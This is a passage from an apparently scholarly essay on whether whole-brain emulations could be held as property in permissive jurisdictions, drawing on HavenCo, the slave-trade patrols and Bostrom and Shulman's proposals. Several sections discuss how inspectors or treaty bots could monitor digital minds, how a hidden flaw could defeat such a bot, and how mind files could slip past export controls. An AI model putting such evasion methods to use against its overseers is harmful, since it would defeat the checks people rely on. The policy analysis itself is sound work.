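The infrastructure was poor because the company put its data centre on a platform that received its equipment by inflatable boat. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with junk traffic, could take the company offline for days. Such a place would suit an emulation host even less, because at 128 kilobits a second, a single terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive, would take about two years to arrive. But these problems are weak evidence about how a host on dry land would fare.

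Goldsmith and Wu emphasise intermediaries in their explanation. In Gannon's summary, Sealand's operators realised they needed card companies to take payments and telephone, satellite and internet companies to carry the data. Lackey said much the same: "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." Gambling sites that wanted to take payments in a country had to set up a company there, and then usually bought their hosting there too.

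Grimmelmann accepts this explanation but thinks it incomplete, and by his own account governments did little. He says the dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's network links than any national government did. Even the film deal collapsed because the Bates family expected pressure that no one had yet applied. Although HavenCo is good evidence that an offshore business depends on intermediaries, it is therefore rather weak evidence that governments can use them to close one. The radio law is a better test because a government did cut off the stations' money and supplies, and most of them closed.

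The shortage of customers seems to me the most damaging cause.

Ten clients on HavenCo's cheapest plan, at $750 a month, would have brought in $90,000 a year. Lackey estimated that HavenCo cost about ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, and few people had a reason to pay the difference. A company that did business in a country had to obey that country's courts wherever it kept its data. One HavenCo customer, which sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers, eventually had to settle a lawsuit with IBM. Professional criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and ordinary file-sharers used free services and accepted the risk. In 2007 the Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, appealed for money to buy Sealand and raised a little over $20,000, while the Bates family wanted hundreds of millions.

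Grimmelmann gives most weight to the last cause, concluding that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little". In a blog post, *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, he writes that suing in Sealand would have been pointless, since its ruler was also its highest judge. Suing elsewhere would have been worse, because a British court that could order Sealand to return HavenCo's property could also order it to take down HavenCo's content, leaving the company with nothing to sell. The crew of a pirate radio ship, the *Laissez Faire*, had met the same problem in 1967, when they sent a distress call reporting a fight and a threat of murder. The British authorities did nothing, on the grounds that the people on board had deliberately put themselves outside the law.

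Still, with only ten customers, HavenCo would have failed even if Sealand had been more honest. It had promised Sealand large payments out of profits that never came, and that debt led to the takeover. The Bates family gained very little from the takeover, but a ruler whose territory held thousands of valuable mind files would have a much stronger motive for one.

### A haven with power stations and fibre

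An owner of emulations needs paying customers and secure title, as HavenCo's clients did, and a gun platform is a poor place to look for either. But the proposed havens for emulations need not be small. Reason's *HavenCo, RIP* (2008) advised anyone planning a data haven to choose a country whose sovereignty other countries respect, and which does not depend on one of them for its internet connection. Many states meet the first condition, and large ones can meet the second.

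Grimmelmann limits his own conclusion in the same way. In *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, he says HavenCo's experience counts against "legal arbitrage through the smallest nation possible". His example of the opposite extreme is Kinakuta, a sultanate in Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon* whose oil wealth lets it stand up to other governments. He thinks that if a data haven could not work there, it could not work anywhere. He adds that a powerful ally might have protected HavenCo from Britain, but would have been a better home for the company than Sealand.

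Hosting in a large state with its own power stations, banks and fibre-optic cables removes the first cause of HavenCo's failure and weakens the second, though how much it weakens the second depends on who controls the intermediaries. *Walter Wriston's World*, a chapter by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how global payments and information came to flow through a few choke points within reach of American authority. *Weaponized Plumbing*, a review of their book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, stresses that the United States in particular has used these networks as weapons. Zittrain had noticed a similar inequality in the courts, where a few powerful countries can hold outsiders to account far more easily than small ones can.

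The argument from intermediaries is strong if the United States protects emulations and much weaker if it does not. A medium-sized protecting state could still punish its own citizens and forbid its own insurers to buy the work, but it could not expect an American bank to cut off an American host for something American law allows.

Demand for a remote haven might also be different. HavenCo's clients could nearly always find a rich country that permitted what they were doing, at a tenth of the price. Owners of emulations would have no such alternative if every rich country freed emulations, so they might put up with high prices and bad connections. But if even one rich country allowed ownership, they would go there, and a remote haven would get as little business as Sealand did.

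Hosting in a large state does not automatically solve the problem of title. The insurance firm could not ask a court at home to recover a mind file that a host had stolen, because nobody can legally own one there and the claim would amount to a confession. A judgment from the host country's courts might be worthless even in other protecting states, since countries can refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with their public policy. The firm would have to rely entirely on the host country's government and judges.

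HavenCo hoped eventually to keep its clients' data encrypted even while processing it, so that its own staff could not read it. If that were practical for emulations, it would make them harder to steal, but the host could still switch them off and demand money to restart them. A seizure would only give the emulations a new owner, perhaps one with less reason to look after them.

An owner would therefore want a country with independent judges. But judges independent enough to protect the owner against the government might also agree to hear a case brought on behalf of an emulation, particularly in a country that allows ownership only because its legislature has never considered the question. Rulers who control the courts could promise that no such case would succeed, but nobody could hold them to any promise they made to the owner.

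### Hosts that lasted

The tolerant hosts that Grimmelmann found doing well in 2012 were mostly ordinary rich countries with differing laws. American servers carried hate speech that European countries forbid, and European servers carried gambling that the United States restricts. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, had moved its website to a hosting company in Arkansas, where hosting was cheap and American free-speech law gave it all the protection it needed.

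These arrangements lasted for reasons that HavenCo could not copy. The United States and the European countries had based their laws on their own views about speech and gambling, not on a wish to attract foreign data, so they had no haven policy that a foreign government could press them to drop. Hosting for other purposes paid for the cables and data centres. A host in the United States could also ask an American court for protection, as Yahoo did against the French judgment.

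Some small jurisdictions also lasted as hosts. A company on the Caribbean island of Nevis was still selling anonymous internet services in 2012, after two earlier firms on Anguilla had stopped. Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted online casinos, won a World Trade Organization ruling against the United States in 2005 over US treatment of foreign gambling services. Sealand could not have brought such a case, because no government recognised it as a state. The ruling may not have helped the casinos much, since a country can also stop its banks from paying them.

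This record, like Delaware's lead in company registration, suggests that owners might choose a jurisdiction with reliable courts, good connections and a large economy over the loosest one. The record also counts against the strong version of the claim, because Europe and the United States each kept their own rules and tolerated some leakage. European governments kept their laws against hate speech even though Europeans could read American hate speech online for years, and the United States did not adopt European gambling law even though Americans could reach European casinos.

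That kind of coexistence would be harder to accept with emulations. A European government can tolerate a foreign website and still protect most of its residents from the site's content, but a protecting state that tolerates a foreign host does nothing for the emulations running there. Those emulations may include copies of people who once lived under the protecting state's law.

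## Two other answers: worldwide inspection and free movement for emulations

A protecting state can cut off an offshore host's money and customers, as Britain did to the radio stations, but this doesn't help emulations already running in the host's building. Two proposals try to help those emulations directly. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, see competition between jurisdictions as a danger and think society must be able to look inside any computer that could run a mind. Chomanski expects the inspectors to become careless or corrupt, and would rather rely on competition between jurisdictions by letting emulations choose who protects them.

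### Looking inside every capable computer

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest "very tentatively" that society "needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. By digital minds they mean emulations and any AI systems that are conscious or otherwise matter morally.

They give several reasons. Someone could create a mind inside a computer, imprison it, abuse it and delete it without anyone outside noticing, so they suggest a counterpart to child protection services. A group of copies may also earn their living from the skills they embody, and a state whose wealth consists mostly of such skills could lose it in a single theft. They write that with digital minds, software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Ordinary laws on wages and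 workplace safety would also have to be enforced inside computers once most people live and work there.

In the insurance example, an inspector could walk into the host's data centre and find the two hundred copies of the assessor. But the inspector's powers would have to extend to every country with suitable machines, because the firm could move its file to any country that refused inspection.

The comparison with kidnapping could also help owners. They fear theft too, so a permissive jurisdiction might willingly sign a treaty against stealing mind files. Inspectors enforcing that treaty would return stolen copies to their owners, and they might treat an escaped emulation as stolen property. How much inspection helps emulations therefore depends on what the treaty forbids. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that AI able to enforce laws permanently could uphold either minority rights or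 tyrannical rule.

### Inspectors that forget

Inspectors who can search every computer can also learn the secrets stored on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people, lists leaks of sensitive information through verification as one of its drawbacks.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a machine, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public, so all sides could check how it worked.

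An earlier paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), describes an international version. Each member state contributes copies of emulations it trusts, and these copies form joint teams that inspect every member's territory. A publicly checkable program protects the teams from tampering. They can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to smuggle out a code, and each inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm. At regular intervals, each whole team returns to an earlier saved state, which erases what it has learned.

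A state that protects emulations might find this last step awkward, because resetting an inspector destroys some of its memories and possibly, on some views, a person. The state would have to let emulations consent to a treatment that it forbids owners to impose.

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss how such schemes could fail. If two rival states jointly build a "treaty bot", their term for an AI system that enforces an agreement, the less skilled state may miss a flaw that the other has hidden in it. The risk is smaller if the less skilled state designs the bot and the other only checks it, but the less skilled state may be unable to build one that works well enough. Wider use of cryptography could make some activities easier to hide. Inspectors also have to know where the machines are, which depends on whether governments can track chips.

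Hanson raised a different doubt about Shulman's paper, which expects emulations with shared values to cooperate on a very large scale, perhaps up to a single world authority. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that teams and firms often share values closely, while nations do so much less. He expects property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the coordination. This is a good reason to doubt that inspection would grow into world government, but inspection itself only requires each state to trust its own few inspectors.

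### Does competition defeat regulation?

This leaves open why a permissive jurisdiction would let the inspectors in. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) argues that the development of human-level software, including emulations, differs in important ways from the spread of nuclear weapons. People sometimes cited the spread of nuclear weapons to support the claim that competition between jurisdictions will defeat any attempt to slow the development of such software.

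In a later summary, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that states have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to other countries, because deterrence has been stable and nuclear states protect their allies. The first country to build AI that can rapidly improve itself might be able to disarm all the others, or might cause an accident that kills everyone.

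Compliance would also be harder to check, because bombs need rare materials and large, distinctive equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of researchers and their computers throughout every member's territory. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish.

This is a serious answer to the claim that competition always wins, but it depends on governments fearing for their own safety. A foreign host running two hundred emulated insurance assessors doesn't threaten any other country's safety. The harm falls on the emulations, who take no part in the negotiations. Other governments would have a selfish reason to act only if owning emulations made a country grow much faster than its rivals.

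Shulman argues in the 2010 paper that something close to this could happen. He describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also test teaching methods or changes to the brain on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

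Shulman shares Hanson's expectation of very fast growth, so he thinks a state that banned these practices could quickly become poorer and militarily weaker than one that allowed them. He writes that other nations "might abandon their regulations to avoid this outcome", or the less regulated country might spread its values, perhaps by force. He thinks only some form of global governance strong enough to control the competition could prevent this.

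This supports the strong version of the claim about permissive jurisdictions, in which protecting states give up their laws. It also supports the premise missing from Hanson's forecast, that ownership is profitable. But the two gains affect growth differently. If deleting copies after each task made them four times as productive, a haven with 1 percent of world output would get two of the 6.63 extra doublings it needs in the earlier arithmetic, and no more after that. Experiments on copies could keep raising productivity for much longer.

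Ownership also matters more for the experiments than for deletion after a short task. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so few free emulations would volunteer, whereas an owner could order the work. Free emulations might agree to be deleted after a short task. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical copy built elsewhere. A protecting state that allowed deletion by consent could keep much of the gain from using copies for short tasks.

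Bostrom and Shulman would be uneasy about relying on consent alone. They warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. They also say it would be undesirable for the most ethically concerned countries or companies to unilaterally adopt rules so burdensome that they could no longer compete. They prefer multilateral action, and in 2023 they thought it too early to call for government regulation. So until other states agree to act, even they would want a protecting state to keep its rules light enough to stay competitive.

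In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013) wrote that AI developers might move to a "safe haven" country to avoid a government takeover, but that other countries might prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad. He also quoted the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued that verifying a ban on AI-driven weapons was "a task beyond the capability of international institutions".

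### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain spent sixty years trying to stop foreigners from trading slaves across the Atlantic. The campaign is useful here only as a precedent for one state trying to enforce a prohibition on others that don't want it.

Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807. Britain was then at war, and the law of war allowed its navy to search neutral ships, so the navy captured foreign slave ships too. After the peace of 1815, a British captain could lawfully stop a foreign ship only if he suspected piracy or the ship's government had agreed.

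Britain therefore used threats, cash payments and moral persuasion to get Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands to sign treaties in 1817, as Martinez recounts in *Slave Trade on Trial*. Under each treaty, either side could search the other's ships. Captured slavers went before a "mixed court" with one judge from each country, and if the judges disagreed, the court drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one side or the other. If the court ruled against a ship, it freed the captives and had the ship auctioned, and part of the money went to the crew that had caught it.

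The courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, although some of those freed, especially in Cuba and Brazil, ended up in apprenticeships that were effectively slavery. In the busiest years, as many as one in five or six slave ships came before a court.

Slave traders responded with regulatory arbitrage. France and the United States had not signed, so traders could avoid searches by flying a French or American flag. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves a decade between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 imported in the 1790s. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but public anger over British boarding parties led to the agreement's suspension in 1845.

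Disputes over which court had power could be deadly. In 1834 a naval officer, Joseph Denman, took charge of a captured ship, the *Maria da Gloria*, with about 400 slaves on board. The mixed court in Rio refused the case because the ship was Portuguese and the court dealt only with Brazilian ones. Denman had to sail back across the Atlantic to the court in Sierra Leone, and 78 of the captives died on the way. An emulation would face a similar danger if its host could delete it while a court argued over who may free it.

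The trade ended when Britain pressed the states behind the ships. In 1839 Parliament authorised seizing Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, and within three years Portugal had signed a stricter treaty. After Brazil let its treaty lapse, the British navy seized ships in Brazilian waters and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil then passed and enforced its own law, and by 1853 its imports of enslaved people had fallen to almost nothing. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. Cuba, the last big importer, began enforcing its ban in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

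### What the campaign cost

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at an average of 1.78 percent of Britain's national income a year over the sixty years.

| What Britain paid or gave up | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
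| The slave trade and its supplies | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices at home | 0.24 |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

The separate items add up to 1.95 percent, somewhat more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give. On either figure, policing was less than 3 percent of the cost. Nearly all the rest was business Britain gave up, or higher prices its people paid, because it had renounced the slave trade and then slavery while its competitors had not. British colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850.

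These figures are strong evidence against the idea that a state must repeal a protective law once business moves abroad. Britain lost most of its share of a major industry to slave economies and still kept its bans. But in 1846 it partly gave way by ending the higher duties on foreign sugar. Those duties had cost British consumers at least £5 million a year for about a decade. After 1846, slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil could compete on equal terms in British shops while the navy went on hunting the ships that carried slaves to the plantations. A protecting state could end up in the same position if it banned ownership of emulations but let its insurers buy from hosts abroad.

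Scholars disagree about why Britain persisted. Kaufmann and Pape mostly credit domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, saw slavery as one of several national sins that God would punish, and at crucial moments they held the balance of power between the main parties. Martinez thinks most people in Britain simply believed that ending the trade was right. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly out of moral conviction.

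All three accounts suggest that a protecting state would need many voters who cared a great deal about emulations abroad. Some of its voters might be unusually committed. For example, if the assessor had also left a copy at home, that copy would be a free citizen and might think of the two hundred copies abroad as her sisters or as herself.

In other ways, protecting states would be worse placed than Britain was. Slavers had to cross an ocean that the British navy dominated, in ships that could be smelled from miles away, whereas a mind file crosses a border through a cable. Inspectors would have to catch emulations at the host's data centre, and even Britain seldom acted on foreign soil. If the strongest country in the world were itself permissive, no country could do what Britain did. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a critical study of Britain's campaign, concludes that the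 campaign suggests using force sparingly.

Sixty years may also be far too long, because in the earlier table a haven that doubled its output every year would overtake a slow-growing world in about seven years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that work on institutions for the rights of digital beings should begin early, because some agreements may be possible only before rapid growth starts.

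### The cloning treaty that never came

An agreement can also fail when almost everyone opposes the practice it would ban. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to prepare a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but Costa Rica, the United States and many others wanted the treaty to ban cloning human embryos for research as well, which Britain, Belgium and several other countries wanted to allow.

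The two camps were almost equal in 2003, when the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which it passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and continued to allow research.

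A treaty on emulations could fail in the same way. Even if every government agreed that nobody may own a complete copy of an adult human being, some might insist on also protecting partial copies, emulated animals or conscious AI systems, and others might refuse to sign a treaty that went that far. If uploading comes in levels, as Andregg holds, governments could disagree about which levels to protect. A narrow treaty would be easier to agree on, but owners could avoid it more easily.

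No known haven for cloning babies emerged despite the lack of a treaty, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born. But the procedure was dangerous and few people wanted it, so this is weak evidence about whether havens would emerge for emulations, which could do profitable work.

### Chomanski's argument for choice

Chomanski worries less about countries that stay outside an agreement than about the officials who would enforce it. He begins with a thought experiment in which a genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life. The child will carry a device that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at any time. Balthasar could accept if everyone always did what justice requires, but he should refuse if everyone were cruel. Chomanski concludes that whether we may create such a vulnerable being depends largely on how we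 can expect others to use their power over it.

Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, so Chomanski wants institutions that give both creators and officials an interest in treating emulations well. If creators need licences, people who want money or prestige from emulations will try to influence whoever grants the licences. Research ethics committees have a disputed record. Even Sandberg's proposal to give emulations legal ownership of their hardware relies on ordinary people to enforce it. Voters could in theory correct bad officials, but Chomanski doubts that they would know or care enough to do so.

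He also considers child protection, the model that Bostrom and Shulman suggest. He cites several studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from investigations by child protective services or from laws requiring people to report abuse. Children usually have parents who love them, and he expects the bond between an emulation and its creator to be much weaker. But his evidence comes from human institutions. An inspector that never tires and can examine every machine might do better, although it would still report to officials who could ignore its findings.

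His alternative has four steps:

1. Emulations can do productive work and so earn an income.
2. They want protection from abuse and will spend part of that income on it.
3. Companies compete to sell them protection, or governments compete for their taxes by offering good conditions.
4. An emulation that is badly treated can switch, so its protectors have a financial reason to look after it.

Chomanski expects competition to help find hidden victims as well, since every unprotected emulation is a potential customer. Secret laboratories would need staff and many resources, and protection companies might detect them by monitoring energy use. He also suggests that people could sign a contract with a protection company before their scan, if emulation preserves personal identity.

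The assessor could have done this. A company paid under contract might have pursued the host when her own government could not. But once the firm sends her file abroad, she cannot see whether the company is doing its job or switch to a competitor if it isn't, so the arrangement works only while somebody outside can act for her.

The first step is the weakest, because owned emulations cannot pay a protection company when their owners receive the money from their work. A company that discovered two hundred owned emulations would have to free them before it could collect, or get its reward from somebody else. Britain's naval crews received such a reward, a share of the proceeds from each captured ship. They could collect it because they were allowed to seize the ship by force.

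Chomanski discusses something similar for emulated animals, which cannot choose a protector or sign a contract. Other people could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. In a footnote, he asks what would happen if jurisdictions narrowed the definition of abuse to attract research, and admits, "I'm not sure how one could solve this problem." An owned human emulation that cannot contact anyone outside is in much the same position as the animals.

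### Who can leave

Competition between jurisdictions favours whoever can take their business elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that the work of each copied assessor sells for $100,000 a year, and her hardware and electricity cost $25,000. A strict country requires rest, monitoring and limits on alteration, which cost another $20,000, and charges $10,000 in tax. A lax country has no such requirements and charges a $5,000 fee.

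If the owner decides where the emulations run, each one yields $45,000 a year in the strict country and $70,000 in the lax one. Moving two hundred emulations to the lax country would earn the owner an extra $5 million a year. Even if the strict country abolished its tax, each emulation would still yield $15,000 a year less there. To get the business back, the country would also have to cut most of its protections.

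Now suppose each emulation keeps what she earns and can move freely. She has $45,000 left after costs in the strict country and $70,000 in the lax one, where a host may copy, alter or delete her. If she values safety at more than $25,000 a year, she chooses the strict country, which collects $2 million in tax from the two hundred. The lax country has to improve its protections to get any of that money. Both governments still want revenue as much as they did, but they now compete for it by offering better treatment.

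Chomanski's proposal works in this second case as long as wages stay high. If competition among copies pushes wages down to 5 percent above the cost of hardware, a possibility raised earlier, an emulation has only $1,250 a year left after paying for her hardware. She cannot afford the strict country and may have to go wherever is cheapest, just as an owner would. Emulations who spent nothing on protection could also outbid the others for computers and make more copies of themselves. Most of the population might then descend from those who chose the least protection, even though free movement gave every emulation a choice.

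To be free to leave, an emulation also needs another host to move to. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, with more independent providers making an emulation less vulnerable. An emulation who can choose among fifty hosts is not much safer if all of them rent machines from the same cloud company, or if none will accept her without her current host's permission.

### Asylum for an escaped copy

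Suppose one of the two hundred persuades an engineer at the host to send a copy of her to a charity in a protecting state. Unlike a human refugee who crosses a border, she has become two people, and the original is still running in the host's building. The firm also still has the mind file and can start as many others as it likes. The escaped copy could give evidence, bring a lawsuit or compete for the insurers' work, but her escape would not directly help those left behind.

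She also arrives as a file and cannot ask for asylum until someone runs her, so the protecting state would have to let the charity run her before anyone had decided her status. Someone would have to pay for the computers while the case went on. The law would also have to recognize her as a person. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their country who have a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, and it covers people with no nationality, but its drafters were not thinking of software.

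The firm would probably say that the engineer had stolen its property. The protecting state could reject that claim, as some courts once did when slaves reached free soil. The case is harder if the engineer really is a thief who wants to put the emulation to work somewhere else, because escape and kidnapping involve the same transfer of data. Officials could ask her whether she wanted to come, but whoever sent her might have altered her so that she would say yes.

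Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review later changes to it and approve or veto them. If police had seized a copy of the assessor's original file from the firm, a court could run it and ask her opinion of the changes. The court would then have another free person to look after, who might know nothing about what had happened abroad.

The escaped copy would also need to earn a living. Her value lies partly in the experience she gained at the firm's expense. Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to limit individual digital minds' ability to sell the valuable intellectual property they embody, because otherwise nobody would pay to train them. If the protecting state enforced such a limit for foreign owners, she would be free but unable to do the job she knew best. She could then hardly become the paying customer that Chomanski's argument requires.

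Copying also creates a problem for the state, which might gladly take in one experienced assessor but be much less willing to take in a million copies of her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of minds that come from illegal mass copying, so that nobody gains by making them. A state could apply such limits to refugees, or accept one copy and forbid her to make more. Either rule would make it harder for a hostile government to flood the state with applicants, but a genuine second escapee from the same host might be refused because the first had already been admitted.

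To give all two hundred emulations a choice, someone would have to reach them inside the host's building. One of Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspectors could ask each of them in private whether she wanted to leave, report only the answers, and forget everything about the firm's business. This would be much less intrusive than searching for every possible crime. But the host's government would have to let the inspector in and the emulations out, and a government that makes its money from owners would have a strong reason to refuse.

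## How easily a mind file can be moved and run elsewhere

Hanson's forecast assumes that owners can get emulations into a permissive jurisdiction whatever the law says at home. To do this, an owner needs a copy of the mind file abroad and a host with enough computers to run it. Nobody has a human mind file to measure, so most estimates of its size multiply a number of brain parts by a number of bytes per part. Published estimates range from less than a gigabyte to far more than all the world's drives could hold, but the ones most useful to an owner fall in a much narrower range.

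### How large the file might be

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), says that a human-scale model needs about 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. The memory figure is for working memory, but it is also a fair guide to the size of the file, because a file that can start a model has to contain almost everything the memory will hold.

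A recent supercomputer run gives a similar number. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has, on a machine in Shenzhen. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes in total. Brain scans determined how many neurons went in each region and how strongly regions were linked, but the software drew the individual connections at random, so the model was not a copy of anyone's brain.

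Random connections take less memory to store than real ones, because a program can regenerate them from a short formula whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. Eugene Izhikevich used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 10¹⁵ synapses on only 27 processors, although one second of brain activity took 50 days. The method would not work for the insurance assessor in the earlier example. Her memories presumably depend on her particular connections, so her file has to list them.

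The table compares the 2025 figures with those in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The last two columns give the time to send each file over a 100-gigabit-per-second line and the number of 30-terabyte drives needed to hold it.

| What the model represents | Data | Operations per second | Time to send | Drives |
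|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (2008) | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ | 67 minutes | 2 |
| Simple neurons, or neurons in five parts (2025) | 1 to 3 petabytes | 10¹⁹ | 22 to 67 hours | 34 to 100 |
| Every neuron and connection (2008) | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 7.4 days | 267 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches (2008) | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 9.3 days | 334 |
| Chemicals inside each neuron (2008) | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 2.5 years | 33,000 |
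| States and locations of proteins (2008) | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ | 2,500 years | 33 million |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the storage and processing an emulation needs vary mostly because no one knows how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. For a network of simple neurons, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* multiplies 10¹⁵ connections by 8 bytes each and gets 8 petabytes. If the chemistry inside neurons matters, it divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and stores the levels of a hundred substances in each, which takes an exabyte. Added detail increases processing more than storage, because finer processes also need more frequent updates. The model of protein states updates 10²¹ quantities a million times a second.

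Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop mostly expected the simple network to be enough, perhaps with some electrical and chemical detail added. That would put the file between 8 petabytes and an exabyte. Sandberg and Bostrom's processing figure for the simple network is probably too low, since the inputs they list multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same as the 2025 estimate.

The 2025 estimate may be too low for a useful worker, because Zanichelli and colleagues leave out hormones and other chemical signals, non-neuronal cells, and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. An assessor who could never learn a new rule or recall yesterday's claims would be worth much less to an insurer. The processing figures are also in doubt, since the report puts a mouse brain at around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations a second), while its website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s.

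Some of the lowest estimates of storage and computing are for something other than a copy of a person. In 1986 Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about 2 bits a second while awake, or roughly 190 megabytes in a lifetime. Nobody knows how to recreate a person from those 190 megabytes. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching a brain's abilities in a brain-like way. But a program could assess claims as well as the assessor does without containing any of her memories. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ operations a second and a petabyte of memory, and warns that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

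At least one of the highest numbers looks like a misprint. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the roadmap's upper figure for storage, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. But the roadmap assumes 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes. That is a hundred billion times smaller and close to the other estimates for that level of detail.

The original images of the brain, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression might shrink them more than a hundredfold, but they would still fill 15 exabytes or more. An owner does not need the images to run a finished model. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that a perfect scan is useless without the rules by which neurons compute, so the owner has to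 export the model's software along with the data. But the owner may need the images to rebuild the model if researchers later discover better rules. If a protecting state seized the images, the host could keep running the emulation but might never be able to improve it.

### Sending it abroad

A line that carries 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours to send one petabyte (8 million gigabits).

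The owner could also ship drives. At 250 megabytes a second, a 30-terabyte drive takes about 33 hours to fill, and a hundred drives take no longer if filled at the same time. With two days for the journey and another 33 hours to read the data at the other end, the transfer takes just under five days. A 100-gigabit line can send about 5 petabytes in that time, so the line is faster for a file of the size estimated in 2025, and drives are faster for anything much larger.

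A petabyte takes 34 drives, which together weigh about 25 kilograms and fit in a suitcase. An exabyte would take more than 20 tonnes of drives. A mind file will be easy to move unless a faithful copy turns out to require the chemistry inside every neuron, in which case moving it will take a freight shipment that customs officers could notice.

The owner has to send the file only once, because the host can start all two hundred assessors from the same copy. Copying within a data centre can be much quicker than sending data between countries. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Google's internal networks, which together can carry 13 petabits a second. In principle, a petabyte would take less than a second at that rate, although the drives at each end would slow the transfer.

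Making the first file would cost far more than copying it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars. He also expects the earliest models to be generic, combining data from many brains. A government that wanted to keep such a model in the country would be protecting an enormous investment that someone could carry abroad in hand luggage.

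### Why an export is hard to undo

A court could order the insurance firm to bring its mind file back to its home country, but the host's copy would still work. Copies are exact, so no one could tell from the returned file how many others exist.

Border officials would have trouble noticing the file leaving the country. Encryption hides what a message contains, though not its size or destination. A sudden transfer of a petabyte from an insurance office to a foreign data centre might look odd, but large companies routinely move that much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, processes more than 500 petabytes a day. An owner could also send the file slowly, since a petabyte spread evenly over a year needs only about 250 megabits a second, which many home fibre connections can carry. If a legislature spends a year debating a ban on ownership, every owner has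 time to send a copy abroad before any [rule on exporting data](#) can apply.

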